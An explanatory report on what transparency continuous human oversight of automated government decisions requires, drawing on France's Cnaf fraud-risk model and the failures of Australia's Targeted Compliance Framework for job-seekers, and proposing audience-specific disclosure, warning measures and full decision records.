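# What transparency requires for continuous human oversight of automated government decisions

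## Automated decisions in government and what continuous oversight means

An automated decision system is software that makes, or substantially shapes, an official decision about a person. Governments use them to grant and refuse benefits, set rates of payment, sort immigration cases, choose prisons for convicted people and pick out households for investigation. France's family benefits agency, Cnaf, pays 13.8 million households every month, and in 2024 the agency and its local offices ran 31.5 million checks on claims, all but about 2.5 million of them automatic, according to Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026). In *The Inscrutable Code?*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025) counted at least 55 automated systems that government in the United Kingdom has used, at least 29 of them from developers whose identity is undisclosed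 or unknown.

An agency normally examines a system before switching it on. Continuous oversight means that people then watch and judge the system, and can correct it, for as long as it runs. How well they do this depends heavily on what they can see.

### From statute to appeal

In a hypothetical case, a woman who works irregular shifts applies for a housing allowance. Parliament has passed an Act that gives the allowance to tenants whose income falls below a limit. The Act leaves gaps, such as whether a one-off bonus counts in the month it arrives or over the year, and policy officials fill them with guidance. Analysts turn the Act and guidance into business rules, each a single instruction such as "if average income over the last three months exceeds the limit, refuse". Programmers write code that carries out the rules. When the woman applies, the software collects data on her earnings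 from the tax authority, her rent from the form and her household members from a register. It produces an output, which might be a weekly amount, a refusal or a flag for further checks. An official action follows, usually a letter, with or without a payment. If she disagrees, she can appeal, first to the agency and then to an ombudsman, tribunal or court.

People work at every stage of that chain. Until the code is written, they make decisions that apply to all claimants, without knowing any individual claimant. Someone may look at a claimant's own case when the data conflict, when an official approves the output, or on appeal. If the refusal was fully automatic, nobody looks at her case before the appeal, and an appeal happens only if she asks for one.

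Errors can enter whenever a rule is converted from one form to another. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, in *Automated Decision Making* (2025), tells Australian federal agencies that every business rule needs authority in legislation, and suggests labelling each rule with the section it comes from. Publishing the rules doesn't show whether the code applies them correctly, so the Ombudsman also wants policy staff to take part in test cases. Data can cause errors too, because two agencies may both hold a field called "income" or "spouse" and mean different things by it. The woman's bonus could therefore be in the right database and still give the wrong answer.

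Australian federal practice, set out in the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), requires express legal authority for a system that itself makes decisions under legislation. The law must also nominate a human, by position or title, as ultimately responsible, and it usually treats the system's decisions as that person's own. This gives the claimant a responsible official, often the head of a department, but it does not ensure that the official knows how the system is behaving.

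### Written rules, statistical models and language models

A written-rule system applies instructions that people wrote. The same version gives the same result for the same facts, and a patient expert can trace each step back to the Act.

A statistical model derives its rules from past cases. Cnaf's model, which helps to choose files for checking, estimates how likely it is that a household was overpaid by more than €600 over six months. It uses logistic regression, an old and fairly readable method that multiplies each characteristic of the file by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. One characteristic is having a child over 19 at home. This is not grounds for suspicion under any statute. Its weight reflects a pattern in earlier files, so comparing the code with the law cannot show whether the weight is right. An overseer has to check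 whether the pattern still holds and for which households it is misleading.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, generate text from patterns in large collections of writing. An agency might use one to summarise the woman's file for an official. These models can have billions of weights, and even specialists would struggle to explain why a summary left out the bonus. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards think automated decisions become more opaque as governments move from rules to statistical methods and then to language models.

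Continuous oversight should cover even software that applies simple legal criteria, because a programmer can miscode a clear criterion and a legislature can change it. Canadian federal policy is narrower. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers everything from fixed rules to generative AI, but excludes software that only automates calculations or applies straightforward legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18. That exclusion makes sense if the concern is machines replacing judgement. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a study of American public benefits, uses a wider definition. It points to repeated failures of rule-based software in health coverage, food assistance and unemployment insurance, and argues that such failures hurt more people, and are harder to trace and repair, than mistakes in applying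 the same criteria by hand.

Systems also differ in how much they leave to people. In the Canadian guide, a decision is fully automated when the system makes it alone, and partially automated when it supplies a score, a summary, a recommendation or an intermediate finding. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards distinguish six degrees, including software that carries out a decision unless a person overrides it and software that replaces a decision a person has already made. Cnaf's risk score is decision support because an inspector decides whether to open a check.

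A system labelled a support tool is in effect making the decision if officials accept its recommendation mainly because a machine produced it, a tendency known as automation bias. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It advises presuming automation wherever officials rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and organising oversight as though the system were acting alone.

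### Oversight, overseers and reviewers

The EDPS defines human oversight as at least one person monitoring how the system operates, evaluating its decisions, and being able to intervene. For the housing allowance, monitoring would include noticing that refusals have doubled since Monday. Evaluating means working out whether those refusals are right. Intervening could mean correcting one of them or stopping the refusal letters altogether. The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" when human involvement improves the quality of decisions and is more than a formality, and "effective" when it tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm.

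The EDPS paper focuses on oversight in real time, when a person can still act before an output takes effect. This is hard to arrange for a system that issues thousands of letters overnight. The EDPS accepts that agencies with high volumes may have to review a sample instead, but acknowledges that the harm may already have happened and that errors in unsampled cases can stay hidden.

Officials often describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of input, output and action. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Key terms*, an Australian government glossary, a human *in* the loop reviews inputs and outputs and makes the final decision. A human *on* the loop supervises a system that otherwise runs by itself, and steps in when needed. When the human is *out* of the loop, the system decides with no human interaction. The meaning of a human *over* the loop is less settled. *Human-in-the-Loop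 (HITL) Systems*, a glossary from the vendor Serco, defines it as the person who sets the framework within which the system operates. In the housing example, the caseworker who approves each refusal is in the loop, the manager watching the day's figures is on it, and the senior official who decided which claims the software may refuse is over it.

A reviewer checks or approves individual decisions, while an overseer is responsible for the system as a whole and may be a senior official, an auditor, an ombudsman or a court. Reviewing individual decisions well is not enough to oversee the system. To take a modest hypothetical case, suppose 400 reviewers each handle 30 claims a day, and a fault causes an error in one claim in 500. Each reviewer would see an error about once in 17 working days and might well correct it as a one-off slip. Across the agency, the fault would affect 24 people a day,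 or more than 5,000 in a working year. Only somebody who can see the cases together is likely to recognise that they share one fault. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban compare definitions of oversight that stop at the single decision with definitions that cover a system's whole life, and judge the broader kind better suited to public benefits.

### Why approval before launch is not enough

Suppose experts test the housing system thoroughly and approve it in March. Their approval covers the software, data, law and claimants as they were at that time, all of which can change.

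When Parliament amends a law, such as an income test, the software keeps applying the old version until somebody updates its business rules. This happened in Australia's system of penalties for job-seekers. The Commonwealth Ombudsman describes updating the rules as an ongoing task for most systems and says their accuracy depends on it. The old rules must also be kept, because a backdated claim may need to be assessed under the version that applied at the time.

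The mix of claimants can change without any official decision. If a large employer closes, for example, the agency may receive hundreds of claims involving redundancy pay, which was rare in the test cases.

In France, for example, the data changed in March 2025, when the government extended pre-filled income declarations to everyone claiming two of its main benefits. Cnaf cited this change, along with changes in regulation, as the reason it needed a new risk model. Yet its ethics committee's minutes show that it was still using its 2018 model in October 2025 (Cnaf, 2025). The replacement came into use in January 2026. In tests between April and July 2025, the new model had been better at identifying files with substantial overpayments. A newer model may perform better for several reasons, so the result does not prove that the old one had deteriorated. But the case shows that a model can stay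 in use for years, including for months after the way people report their income has changed.

Canada's guide treats a system as new if the department upgrades its analytical capabilities, changes the population it covers or uses it for another service. Routine maintenance, security patches and retraining that does not significantly affect how the model functions do not count. Somebody has to judge what is significant, and software that changes in small steps might never trigger a new review. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* partly addresses this problem by requiring departments to review their impact assessment on a schedule as well as after changes in functionality or scope.

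As caseworkers who once calculated the allowance by hand retire, their successors have only used the automated system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman asks agencies to keep trained officers who can make a decision manually and explain it. Staff need the same skills to notice when the system has made a wrong decision.

### What transparency has to deliver

The Open Government Partnership's *Automated Decision-Making, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence* defines algorithmic transparency as the ability of people inside or outside an organisation to obtain information about a system and to monitor, test, critique or evaluate its logic, procedures and performance. This definition covers two of the EDPS's three elements, monitoring and evaluating, but leaves out intervening. The omission matters for a system in daily use because even perfect information can arrive too late for anyone to use it.

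Continuous oversight places three requirements on information. Monitoring requires *current* information about the version now running and the people it now affects. Evaluating requires information that is *intelligible to a named person*, since a table of model weights may be clear to a statistician and useless to the department head whom the law holds responsible. Information that is easy to read does not guarantee understanding. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which incorrect machine recommendations with limited but easily interpretable explanations significantly reduced the accuracy of their choices. Intervening requires information *early enough to act on*, which may mean before the letters go out, before the next payment run or before the deadline for an appeal.

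Disclosure of source code can fail on all three counts. The French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained code for Cnaf's risk model after legal proceedings, but only for versions used between 2010 and 2018, as the trade union CGT Finances reported. Cnaf refused to release the newer version because it said fraudsters could use it to construct false claims. The disclosed code therefore described the wrong model for a parent whom the newer version had selected, and it came too late to prevent the check on a parent whom an old version had selected in, say, 2016. Neither parent could be expected to get an explanation from program code. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a 2025 ruling on private credit scoring, in which the judges held that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

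Cnaf did considerably better in January 2026, when it published the code of its new model, including the variables, their weights and how they combine. A statistician can now work out how a file gets its score but cannot tell from the code alone how often the score picks out the wrong households, or how the resulting checks affect them. ENAR's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a statement from a coalition that is suing the agency, welcomes the release but calls transparency alone "not enough". It cites an internal Cnaf study from 2025 that, by the coalition's account, recognised discriminatory effects. The coalition is a party to the dispute, but France's official rights ombudsperson, the Défenseur des droits, makes a related criticism in *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), which says that automation's effects on the people it targets are poorly evaluated.

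### Who needs to see what

Commissioner Catherine Holmes led the public inquiry into Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax data against welfare records and sent out debt notices without adequate human checking. As quoted in iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, she wanted a clear path to review for affected people, a plain-language account of the process on departmental websites, and access to business rules and algorithms. One document could hardly provide all of that. People rely on transparency to answer different questions, which for the housing allowance divide roughly as follows.

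| Audience | Question to answer | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Is this output right for this claimant? | The facts behind it and their source, the rules or factors that drove it, any evidence pointing the other way |
| Senior official | Should the system keep running as it is? | Trends in refusals, errors, complaints and successful appeals; recent changes to law and software; known faults |
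| Auditor | Does the system work as the agency believes? | Software versions, change history, test results, and enough case data to check decisions independently |
| Court or tribunal | Was the decision lawful? | The legal power, the rules that applied on that date, the reasons, the responsible official |
| Affected person | Accept the decision or contest it? | Which personal data counted and how, what would have changed the result, how and by when to appeal |
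| Public | Should government use this system, and on what terms? | That it exists, what it is for, how it works in plain words, its results over time |

Reasons for secrecy do not apply equally to every row. An agency may have a fair case for keeping some fraud criteria off its website to prevent cheating, but that does not justify withholding them from a judge or an auditor. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets in the credit-scoring case. A company that considers information protected must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the affected person may see. Cnaf's litigation shows how far practice can be from that. According to La Quadrature du Net (2026), one of the claimants, the agency published its new model on 15 January, but five days later it was still arguing before France's highest administrative court that the version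 at issue in the case should stay secret.

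## How a system becomes too complex for its overseers to follow

The Targeted Compliance Framework, Australia's system of penalties for job-seekers, has run since 1 July 2018. Its software kept applying an old version of the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman has investigated the system twice, and the consulting firm Deloitte examined its code, paperwork and governance in the first half of 2025. Their findings describe in some detail how the people in charge lost track of what the system was doing.

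### Demerits, zones and penalties

Many Australians on unemployment benefits must meet "mutual obligations", such as applying for a set number of jobs and attending appointments. The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises people who repeatedly fail to do so without a good reason. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), most recipients of the main benefit received less than $840 a fortnight in 2025, compared with an estimated poverty line of $978 for a single adult.

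Everyone begins in the Green Zone. A person who misses an obligation without a valid reason gets a demerit point and moves to the Warning Zone. After the third demerit, their employment services provider, a contracted organisation that helps people look for work, interviews them to check whether the obligations suit them. After the fifth, Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, makes its own assessment. If it finds them incapable of meeting their obligations, they return to the Green Zone. Otherwise, they enter the Penalty Zone, where they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' payment for the second. After the third, their payment is cancelled, and they must wait four weeks and apply again. People leave the Penalty Zone after three months without a failure.

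A missed obligation can also suspend a payment until the person gets back in touch. Anyone who does not meet this "reconnection requirement" within four weeks may lose the payment altogether, under a different section of the same Act.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sets the policy and runs the main software. Providers record missed obligations and judge the reasons for them until a person reaches the Penalty Zone, when officials at Services Australia take over. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) cites an internal document that listed 41 key decisions. Software made 30 of them alone and had a substantial part in seven more.

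### More than 370 rules

The department gave Deloitte documents listing more than 370 business rules. Many had no consistent link to any law or policy. The documents also mixed rules about who should receive a penalty, which need a legal basis, with technical rules that staff had added to keep the software working.

Deloitte tried to match 368 of the rules to the law or policy behind them and to the code. It fully matched 83 (23 per cent) and partly matched 192. Another 62 either had no support in law or policy or did not appear in the code, and Deloitte found no evidence either way for the remaining 31. The reviewers warned that poor documentation had made the matching partly subjective, so the totals are approximate. An incomplete match does not prove that a rule produced unlawful decisions, although some unmatched rules concerned direct requirements of the Act. Deloitte reissued the review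 in September 2025 to correct faulty citations and a mistaken summary of a court case. Those errors do not affect the rule count, which is based on the department's own documents and code.

The software's original design was sounder. It kept rules in a rules engine, separate from the rest of the program, which should have let staff replace one rule without affecting the others. But under pressure from policy changes and faults, staff often hard-coded new rules, writing them directly into the program, or released emergency fixes that departed from the design. Some functions came to duplicate others, and business rules ended up in several layers of the code. Programmers left few explanatory comments and few tests of individual components. Some interviewees did not believe anyone could predict the full effect of a patch.

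Limited funding for maintenance was part of the reason. Department staff told Deloitte that they put off repairing known defects unless these directly affected payments. Deloitte accepted that funding was limited but thought this did not fully explain the lack of direction, since the department also did not always follow its own testing and change-control policies.

### The defects and the repair

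Deloitte reported three "defect issues", which together harmed at least 1,326 people.

| Found | What the software did | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Two separate errors kept people in the Penalty Zone too long | 1,165 |
| February 2024 | After the repair of those errors, it failed to release people from the Penalty Zone when they lost a demerit | 73 |
| May 2024 | It moved people into the Penalty Zone before their capability assessment was complete | 88 |

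The fault in the repair applied 99 wrong penalties and ran for six months before anyone found it. Deloitte thought "defect" a poor word for the other faults, because the software was doing what its builders had told it to do, and they had mistranslated the policy. A test that compares code with its specification would pass such software every time. Deloitte also put the detected error rate below 0.01 per cent, which excludes any errors nobody has found.

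Deloitte and the Ombudsman give different accounts of when the department learned of the earliest errors. Deloitte wrote that two defects had been in the system from the start and went undetected for more than five years. According to the Ombudsman's timeline, IT staff identified the first error in April 2020. The timeline also links the second error to policy changes in December 2020, in which case it cannot date from 2018. Neither report resolves the conflict over the second error's origin.

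Both accounts may be right about the date of discovery. The staff who check the program found in July 2023 that people were receiving wrong penalties, but IT staff had by then known of an error in the code for three years. The department released its repairs in August and September 2023, about 40 months after the first discovery.

A programmer may notice that a date calculation is wrong without knowing that it costs somebody a week's income. The policy officials who know what a wrong penalty means may never open the defect register. It is unclear from the Ombudsman's timeline which of these people spoke to each other in 2020, or whether the IT staff understood the consequences. But one of the department's bug lists gave no clear owner for several bugs, which shows how a finding could go unresolved. The department also did not routinely analyse complaints for patterns, which might have revealed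 the same error. If an auditor had asked in 2021 whether the department knew of any errors, staff in different parts of the department could honestly have given different answers.

Similarly, Deloitte found that in May 2025 senior officials directly accountable for the program, its design and its policy still did not know that the software departed from the safeguards in their own documents. The department's Secretary, its most senior official, had already publicly acknowledged the problems.

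### From "must" to "may"

In April 2022, a one-word amendment to the Act made a different set of decisions unlawful. Until then, if a person in the Penalty Zone persistently failed to meet obligations and had no reasonable excuse, the decision-maker had to reduce or cancel the payment. The amendment replaced "must" with "may" because, according to the government's explanatory memorandum, a penalty might have no practical effect or might be the wrong response. For instance, somebody might miss a morning appointment but turn up in the afternoon. An official who rejected an excuse now also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate for that person.

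The software had no step for that question. Once an official recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse for a third failure, the software cancelled the payment automatically. The officials did not consider the question themselves either, because neither agency had changed its processes.

The department had drafted the amendment believing that it described existing practice. Its policy team assumed that the legal team knew cancellations were automatic, while the legal team assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording implied. The legal team later explained that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions". Either assumption might be reasonable on its own, but because the teams relied on them, nobody compared the new wording with the software.

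Services Australia came close to doing so. In April 2021, while the bill was in draft, it asked the department for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting about its questions was "critically important". The department answered that the bill would support existing processes without changing them, and that it understood Services Australia had found that the bill would not affect its work. The Ombudsman found no record of further concerns or of how Services Australia had reached that view. The bill went to Parliament a month after the exchange.

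Several layers of quality control then missed the error because they compared decisions with documents or beliefs that contained the same mistake. Before each release, the department tested its software against business rules that were out of date. Services Australia's quality checkers looked for decisions that lacked support in legislation, but the Ombudsman thought they were unlikely to have flagged automatic cancellation because they shared the general belief that it had such support. A formal agreement between the two agencies provided for case studies on request, but the Ombudsman doubted that these would have helped.

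Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023, while advising the department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped these cancellations on 4 July 2024, without announcing it publicly. The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have stopped them in September, but considered that by March it knew enough to do so. He concluded that the department had passed the risk to job-seekers by continuing the cancellations.

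The software made 985 unlawful cancellations in this period, affecting 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The cancellations were unlawful because no official had weighed each person's circumstances, though some of the 964 might have lost their payments anyway if an official had done so. By 1 December 2025 the department had recommended immediate compensation in 651 cases, and 604 people had received a total of about $873,000. The Ombudsman judged the approach unfair because it expected people to find old records to support further claims for an error the agency had made.

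### An order that did not reach the software

On 24 September 2024 the department decided to pause another kind of cancellation, for people who miss the four-week limit for reconnecting. The software still cancelled 45 people's payments on that ground between October and December. This count is separate from the 964 people whose payments were cancelled under a different section of the Act until July, and from the 1,326 people affected by the coding defects. Adding the three figures would give a meaningless total and might count some people twice.

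Deloitte blamed disjointed and poorly managed governance, but the state of the code may also have contributed. An official's decision to pause a function takes effect only when somebody finds every place in the program that can trigger it, which is hard when rules sit in several layers and no complete map exists. Stopping the system therefore required the same knowledge the department lacked when it tried to repair it.

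In late September 2024 the department discovered another fault in the reconnection rule. The software counted the 28 days from the notice of the original failure instead of from the notice of the requirement to reconnect, so people had two days fewer than the law allowed. Nobody has published an official count of those affected. Economic Justice Australia, whose member centres give legal help on welfare, estimates that about 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally. The Ombudsman's second report notes concerns about reconnection cancellations and cites press coverage of a similar figure, but does not adopt a number.

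### The return of the penalties

By March 2025 the Secretary had also paused payment reductions for persistent failures and payment cancellations for people who had lost a job through their own conduct, but suspensions for missed obligations continued. In December 2025 the Ombudsman's second report found that other agencies or officials overturned a high share of providers' decisions, and that automatic suspension in the Penalty Zone made it harder for people to challenge a penalty. The department accepted the recommendations that concerned it (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report*, 2025).

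Suspensions for refusing work and cancellations for failing to reconnect within four weeks resumed on 26 October 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2026). This cancellation function had cancelled 45 payments after the order to stop. The department expects the remaining paused powers to return in early 2027.

The Act that changed "must" to "may" also required the Secretary to make a safeguard called the Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on fairness, human rights, transparency, privacy and accessibility in digital employment services. The Act set no deadline. The department prepared drafts in 2022 and 2023, then waited for the government's wider reform of automated decisions, which followed the Robodebt inquiry. In 2025 the Ombudsman responded that the Secretary could have made the rules and revised them later. The rules were still a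 draft after a public consultation in September 2026.

In a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026), five organisations on the department's own reference group for the Targeted Compliance Framework objected to the restart. They said that the department had not adequately shown how its processes would prevent unlawful decisions, and had not satisfactorily answered their questions about whether suspensions were lawful. They also expected people to have trouble getting help, because callers to the phone line for disputing penalties often waited more than three hours. The groups oppose all compulsory activities, so better software would not satisfy them, but whether their narrower complaint about unanswered legal questions holds depends on what evidence the department can produce.

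The department had given its main assurances in August. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (Duggan, 2026), its Secretary promised that paused powers would return only once he was satisfied that the decision processes and IT systems would work as intended and within the law. The October restart depended on successful testing, better guidance and additional safeguards. Powers to reduce or cancel payments for persistent failures would wait for changes that ensure human involvement where the law requires it. These conditions are sensible, but the department's own head decides whether it has met them. The department says it is still testing and mapping every process that might affect a payment.

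### How overseers lose track

Software grows harder to follow partly because its rules affect one another. A set of *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 370 rules make 68,265, and adding one more rule creates another 370. Most pairs don't interact, but nobody can tell which ones do without a map. The failed repair of 2023 involved one such interaction. Staff changed how long people stayed in the Penalty Zone, and the software then mishandled people who lost a demerit while they were there. Testing either function alone could have missed this error.

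Patching also makes the next patch more likely. To replace an old rule safely, a programmer needs to know what it was for and what else depends on it. Without that knowledge, it seems safer to leave the rule alone and add an exception. Deloitte described this pattern in the Targeted Compliance Framework, where missing documentation meant that code was added when it should simply have been replaced, and the program kept growing. The additions then made the remaining documents less accurate.

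Providers, Services Australia and three or four teams within the department were each responsible for part of the process. Each could do its own part competently while relying on a false belief about the next part. Nobody had the daily job of overseeing the whole process. Legal and policy staff got involved after a problem had already appeared, and IT staff sometimes changed the logic of penalties without consulting them.

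An organisation loses expertise when the people who hold it leave. By 2025, Deloitte could not establish how the original errors had got into the software or what testing it had undergone before launch. The government had also split the department in two in July 2022, three months after the amendment took effect. These facts show how little an organisation may retain of the reasoning behind a system it still uses every day, though they don't prove that departing staff caused any of the errors.

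Suppliers can change a system without anyone in government touching it. If the housing agency uses a company's language model to summarise files and the company replaces it with a newer version, the summaries might start leaving out one-off bonuses, with nothing recorded in the agency's change log. A database product or a data feed from another agency can change in the same way. The Targeted Compliance Framework is not evidence of this problem, because its known errors came from the department's own design and changes, but an agency that cannot keep track of its own changes is poorly equipped to notice changes made by others.

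### Four theories of organisational failure

Researchers who study industrial accidents described several of these patterns long before governments automated welfare penalties. Their theories explain different parts of the Australian case, but none explains all of it.

After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can readily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another so quickly that there is little time to intervene. The repair that created a new error is an example of interactive complexity. Perrow had classed welfare agencies as complex but loosely coupled, since an odd result could wait until somebody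 sorted it out. Automation tightened the coupling. In the Targeted Compliance Framework, recording one answer cancelled a payment at once.

Perrow's account fits the 964 unlawful cancellations much less well. They happened because one step in the software stayed the same after a word in the Act changed. A lawyer and a programmer could have compared the two directly, so the failure should not be excused as inevitable.

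The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen thought the danger came from ordinary adaptation. *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) describes work as bounded by financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Managers push away from the first and staff from the second, so daily practice drifts towards the third. A shortcut that causes no accident makes the next one look reasonable. The maintenance of the software largely fits this pattern, since staff with little money chose quick repairs and put off fixing defects that seemed harmless.

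But migration cannot explain some of the errors, because they were there on the first day. In 2022, Parliament changed the limits of lawful action, which made the agency's process unlawful even though the process itself had not changed. Rasmussen's industrial settings differ in this respect, because amending a law does not change the properties of steam or steel.

Another American sociologist, Diane Vaughan, studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she traced how engineers and managers repeatedly saw damage to the booster rockets' seals, judged it acceptable, and used each judgement as the basis for the next. She called this the normalisation of deviance. An error that persisted from 2020 to 2023 looks like an example, but confirming this would require evidence that staff saw wrong penalties and came to accept them. The published account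 shows only that IT staff identified an error.

Vaughan's less famous idea of "structural secrecy", from the same book, fits better. Divisions, hierarchies and reporting routines keep people from understanding information that their own organisation holds, even though nobody means to conceal it. This describes the situation of the IT staff in 2020, the policy and legal teams in 2021 and the senior officials in May 2025. It does not describe the months after March 2024, when the department had the relevant knowledge, including draft legal advice, but chose to wait and continued to cancel payments.

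In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on process plants and flight decks, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation takes over routine work and leaves people to monitor the system and step in when it fails. Stepping in demands the most skill, but people lose skill when they no longer practise. In the Australian case, staff had to reverse-engineer the software to find out how it had reached a decision, and interviewees described heavy reliance on the system to handle everything. This is consistent with lost skill, but proving it would require comparing what staff could do in 2018 with what they could do later. Bainbridge's argument is weakest for the discretion introduced in 2022. Officials had never exercised it, so they had no skill to lose, and the software kept them from developing any.

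Of the four, structural secrecy explains most of the case. It also suggests why an unlawful letter can be harder to detect than a failed seal, which eventually causes a visible accident. A cancellation without legal grounds looks the same on a screen as a lawful one, and the person who receives it may well assume that the government has followed its own rules.

### Signs of lost control

An agency can check for these conditions before they harm anyone. Most of the measures below need only records that a well-run department should already have.

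| Measure | How to take it | In the Targeted Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Rules without a confirmed source | Match each rule to a section of law or a policy, and to the code | 285 of 368 rules lacked a full match in 2025 |
| Delay after a change in the law | Count the days until somebody checks the affected rules | About 17 months, and then by chance |
| Age of the oldest known error | Count from its first identification to its repair | About 40 months |
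| Repairs that cause new errors | Link each new error to the change that produced it | At least one, which ran for six months |
| Emergency fixes per release | Count changes that bypass normal design and review | Frequent, according to Deloitte |
| Time to reconstruct one decision | Time staff as they explain a closed case | Staff had to reverse-engineer the software |

The department could have made the first of these checks before the 2018 launch, and it might have exposed the rules that the system's builders had mistranslated. Only the second would have been certain to catch the 2022 problem, provided the checker read the new wording rather than relying on the department's stated intention. An agency should therefore start the time limit for checking with every amendment, including those it believes change nothing.

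These measures come from hindsight about one system, so they cannot establish the level at which a minister should worry. The trend in a single system is probably more informative than a comparison between agencies that count differently. A fall in emergency fixes may mean that the software has become more stable, or that the maintenance budget has run out and staff have stopped repairing it. Managers who are criticized for the number of emergency fixes may also start to label urgent changes as routine. Both problems are easier to spot when overseers also track the age of the oldest known error.

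An overseer can also test for the divided understanding that did so much damage in 2022 by separately asking a lawyer, a policy official, a programmer and a caseworker what happens after an official rejects a claimant's excuse. If they describe different processes, at least one of them is wrong, and the overseer can find out who before the next amendment.

Timing how long staff take to reconstruct a decision tests more of the organisation than any of the other checks. Each quarter, an agency could draw 20 closed cases at random and give them to staff who handled none of them. Without help from the original programmers, the staff would have to identify the facts, the rule and software version in force on that date, the legal power and the responsible official. If the median time rises from two hours to two days, the documents, the code or the staff's knowledge of them has deteriorated, even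 if all 20 decisions were correct. The agency should count cases that nobody can reconstruct separately, because leaving them out would make the median look better even as more cases became impossible to reconstruct.

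## Tracing a decision from the law to the person affected

Staff can reconstruct an old decision only from what the agency stored at the time. Suppose the woman in the housing example receives her allowance for a year, until the software suspends it in May 2026. If her file holds only the date and the words "income over limit", nobody in 2031 can tell whether the tax authority sent a wrong figure, the software applied an outdated rule, or the suspension was correct.

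### What a decision record holds

In this invented case, the allowance stops when a tenant's average income over three months exceeds €2,000. The woman's employer paid her a one-off €1,500 bonus in April. Under guidance in force since 1 April, the agency should spread such bonuses over twelve months, but the software still counts the whole sum in the month it arrives. A full decision record might look like this.

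| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs and their source | Earnings of €1,700, €1,650 and €3,250 for February to April, from the tax authority's file of 4 May; €1,500 of the April figure carries the employer's code for a bonus |
| Rule and version | Rule 112, version 3, in software release 8.4: suspend if the three-month average exceeds €2,000 |
| Output | Average of €2,200; suspension from 15 May; letter of 12 May |
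| Legal power | Section 14(2) of the Housing Allowance Act, as it stood on 12 May; responsible official: Director of Payments |
| Human judgement and reasons | None before the letter. On 3 June a reviewer upheld the suspension: "Earnings match tax file" |
| Limits and appeal | No finding that she hid income; ends if the average falls to €2,000 or below; appeal to the review office within 60 days |
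| Later changes | 6 July, on appeal: average of €1,825 with the bonus spread over twelve months; end of suspension; payment of arrears |

An outsider who repeats the calculation gets €2,200, so the software applied rule 112 correctly. The outsider can then follow the bonus code to the April guidance, under which the bonus adds only €125 a month and the average is €1,825. The error is therefore in the rule, and other tenants with recent bonuses may have lost money too. The reviewer's note shows that the reviewer checked the earnings but not the rule.

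The record has to contain the earnings themselves, or a link to a copy that won't change, because the tax authority may later correct its database. The agency must also keep a working copy of release 8.4. It would need to keep the weights if it used a statistical model, or the instructions, input and output if it used a language model, since the supplier may withdraw that version of the language model and even the same version can give a different answer when run again.

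Later entries need their own dates and should leave the earlier ones in place. Brandes (2026), an independent researcher, points out in *Record Sufficiency* that American courts judge an agency's action on the grounds it gave when it acted and distrust reasons that appear afterwards. Brandes argues that a record should let a reader explain a decision, see the limits of what it establishes, work it out again and challenge it. The table's row on limits and appeal follows from that argument. Without that row, another agency might read "suspended" as a finding of fraud.

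Government agencies need such records even for decisions that look mechanical. Brandes would keep them only for claims that a mechanical rule cannot settle, and thinks an ordinary event log is enough for the rest. But the Australian payment cancellations looked mechanical to everyone involved, and they were unlawful because the law had begun to require judgement. An agency that decides in advance which decisions are simple may be relying on the same mistake that the record should expose.

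*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) surveyed more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions and found none that captured the whole path to a decision, partly because data, models and rules sit in different layers of software. A companion paper, *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), describes the proposed replacement, which has fields for links between systems. In the housing case, those fields would identify the tax authority's file. *Brain API* (2026) compared a purpose-built record with the log of a common type of software that admits or rejects requests. The record contained answers to all six of an auditor's questions, while the log contained answers to two. The paper tested its own system with its own questions, so the result is weak evidence about other systems. But two of the four questions the log could not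 answer concerned rejected alternatives, which matter in welfare too. For example, an official might reasonably ask whether the software could have requested a payslip before it suspended the payment.

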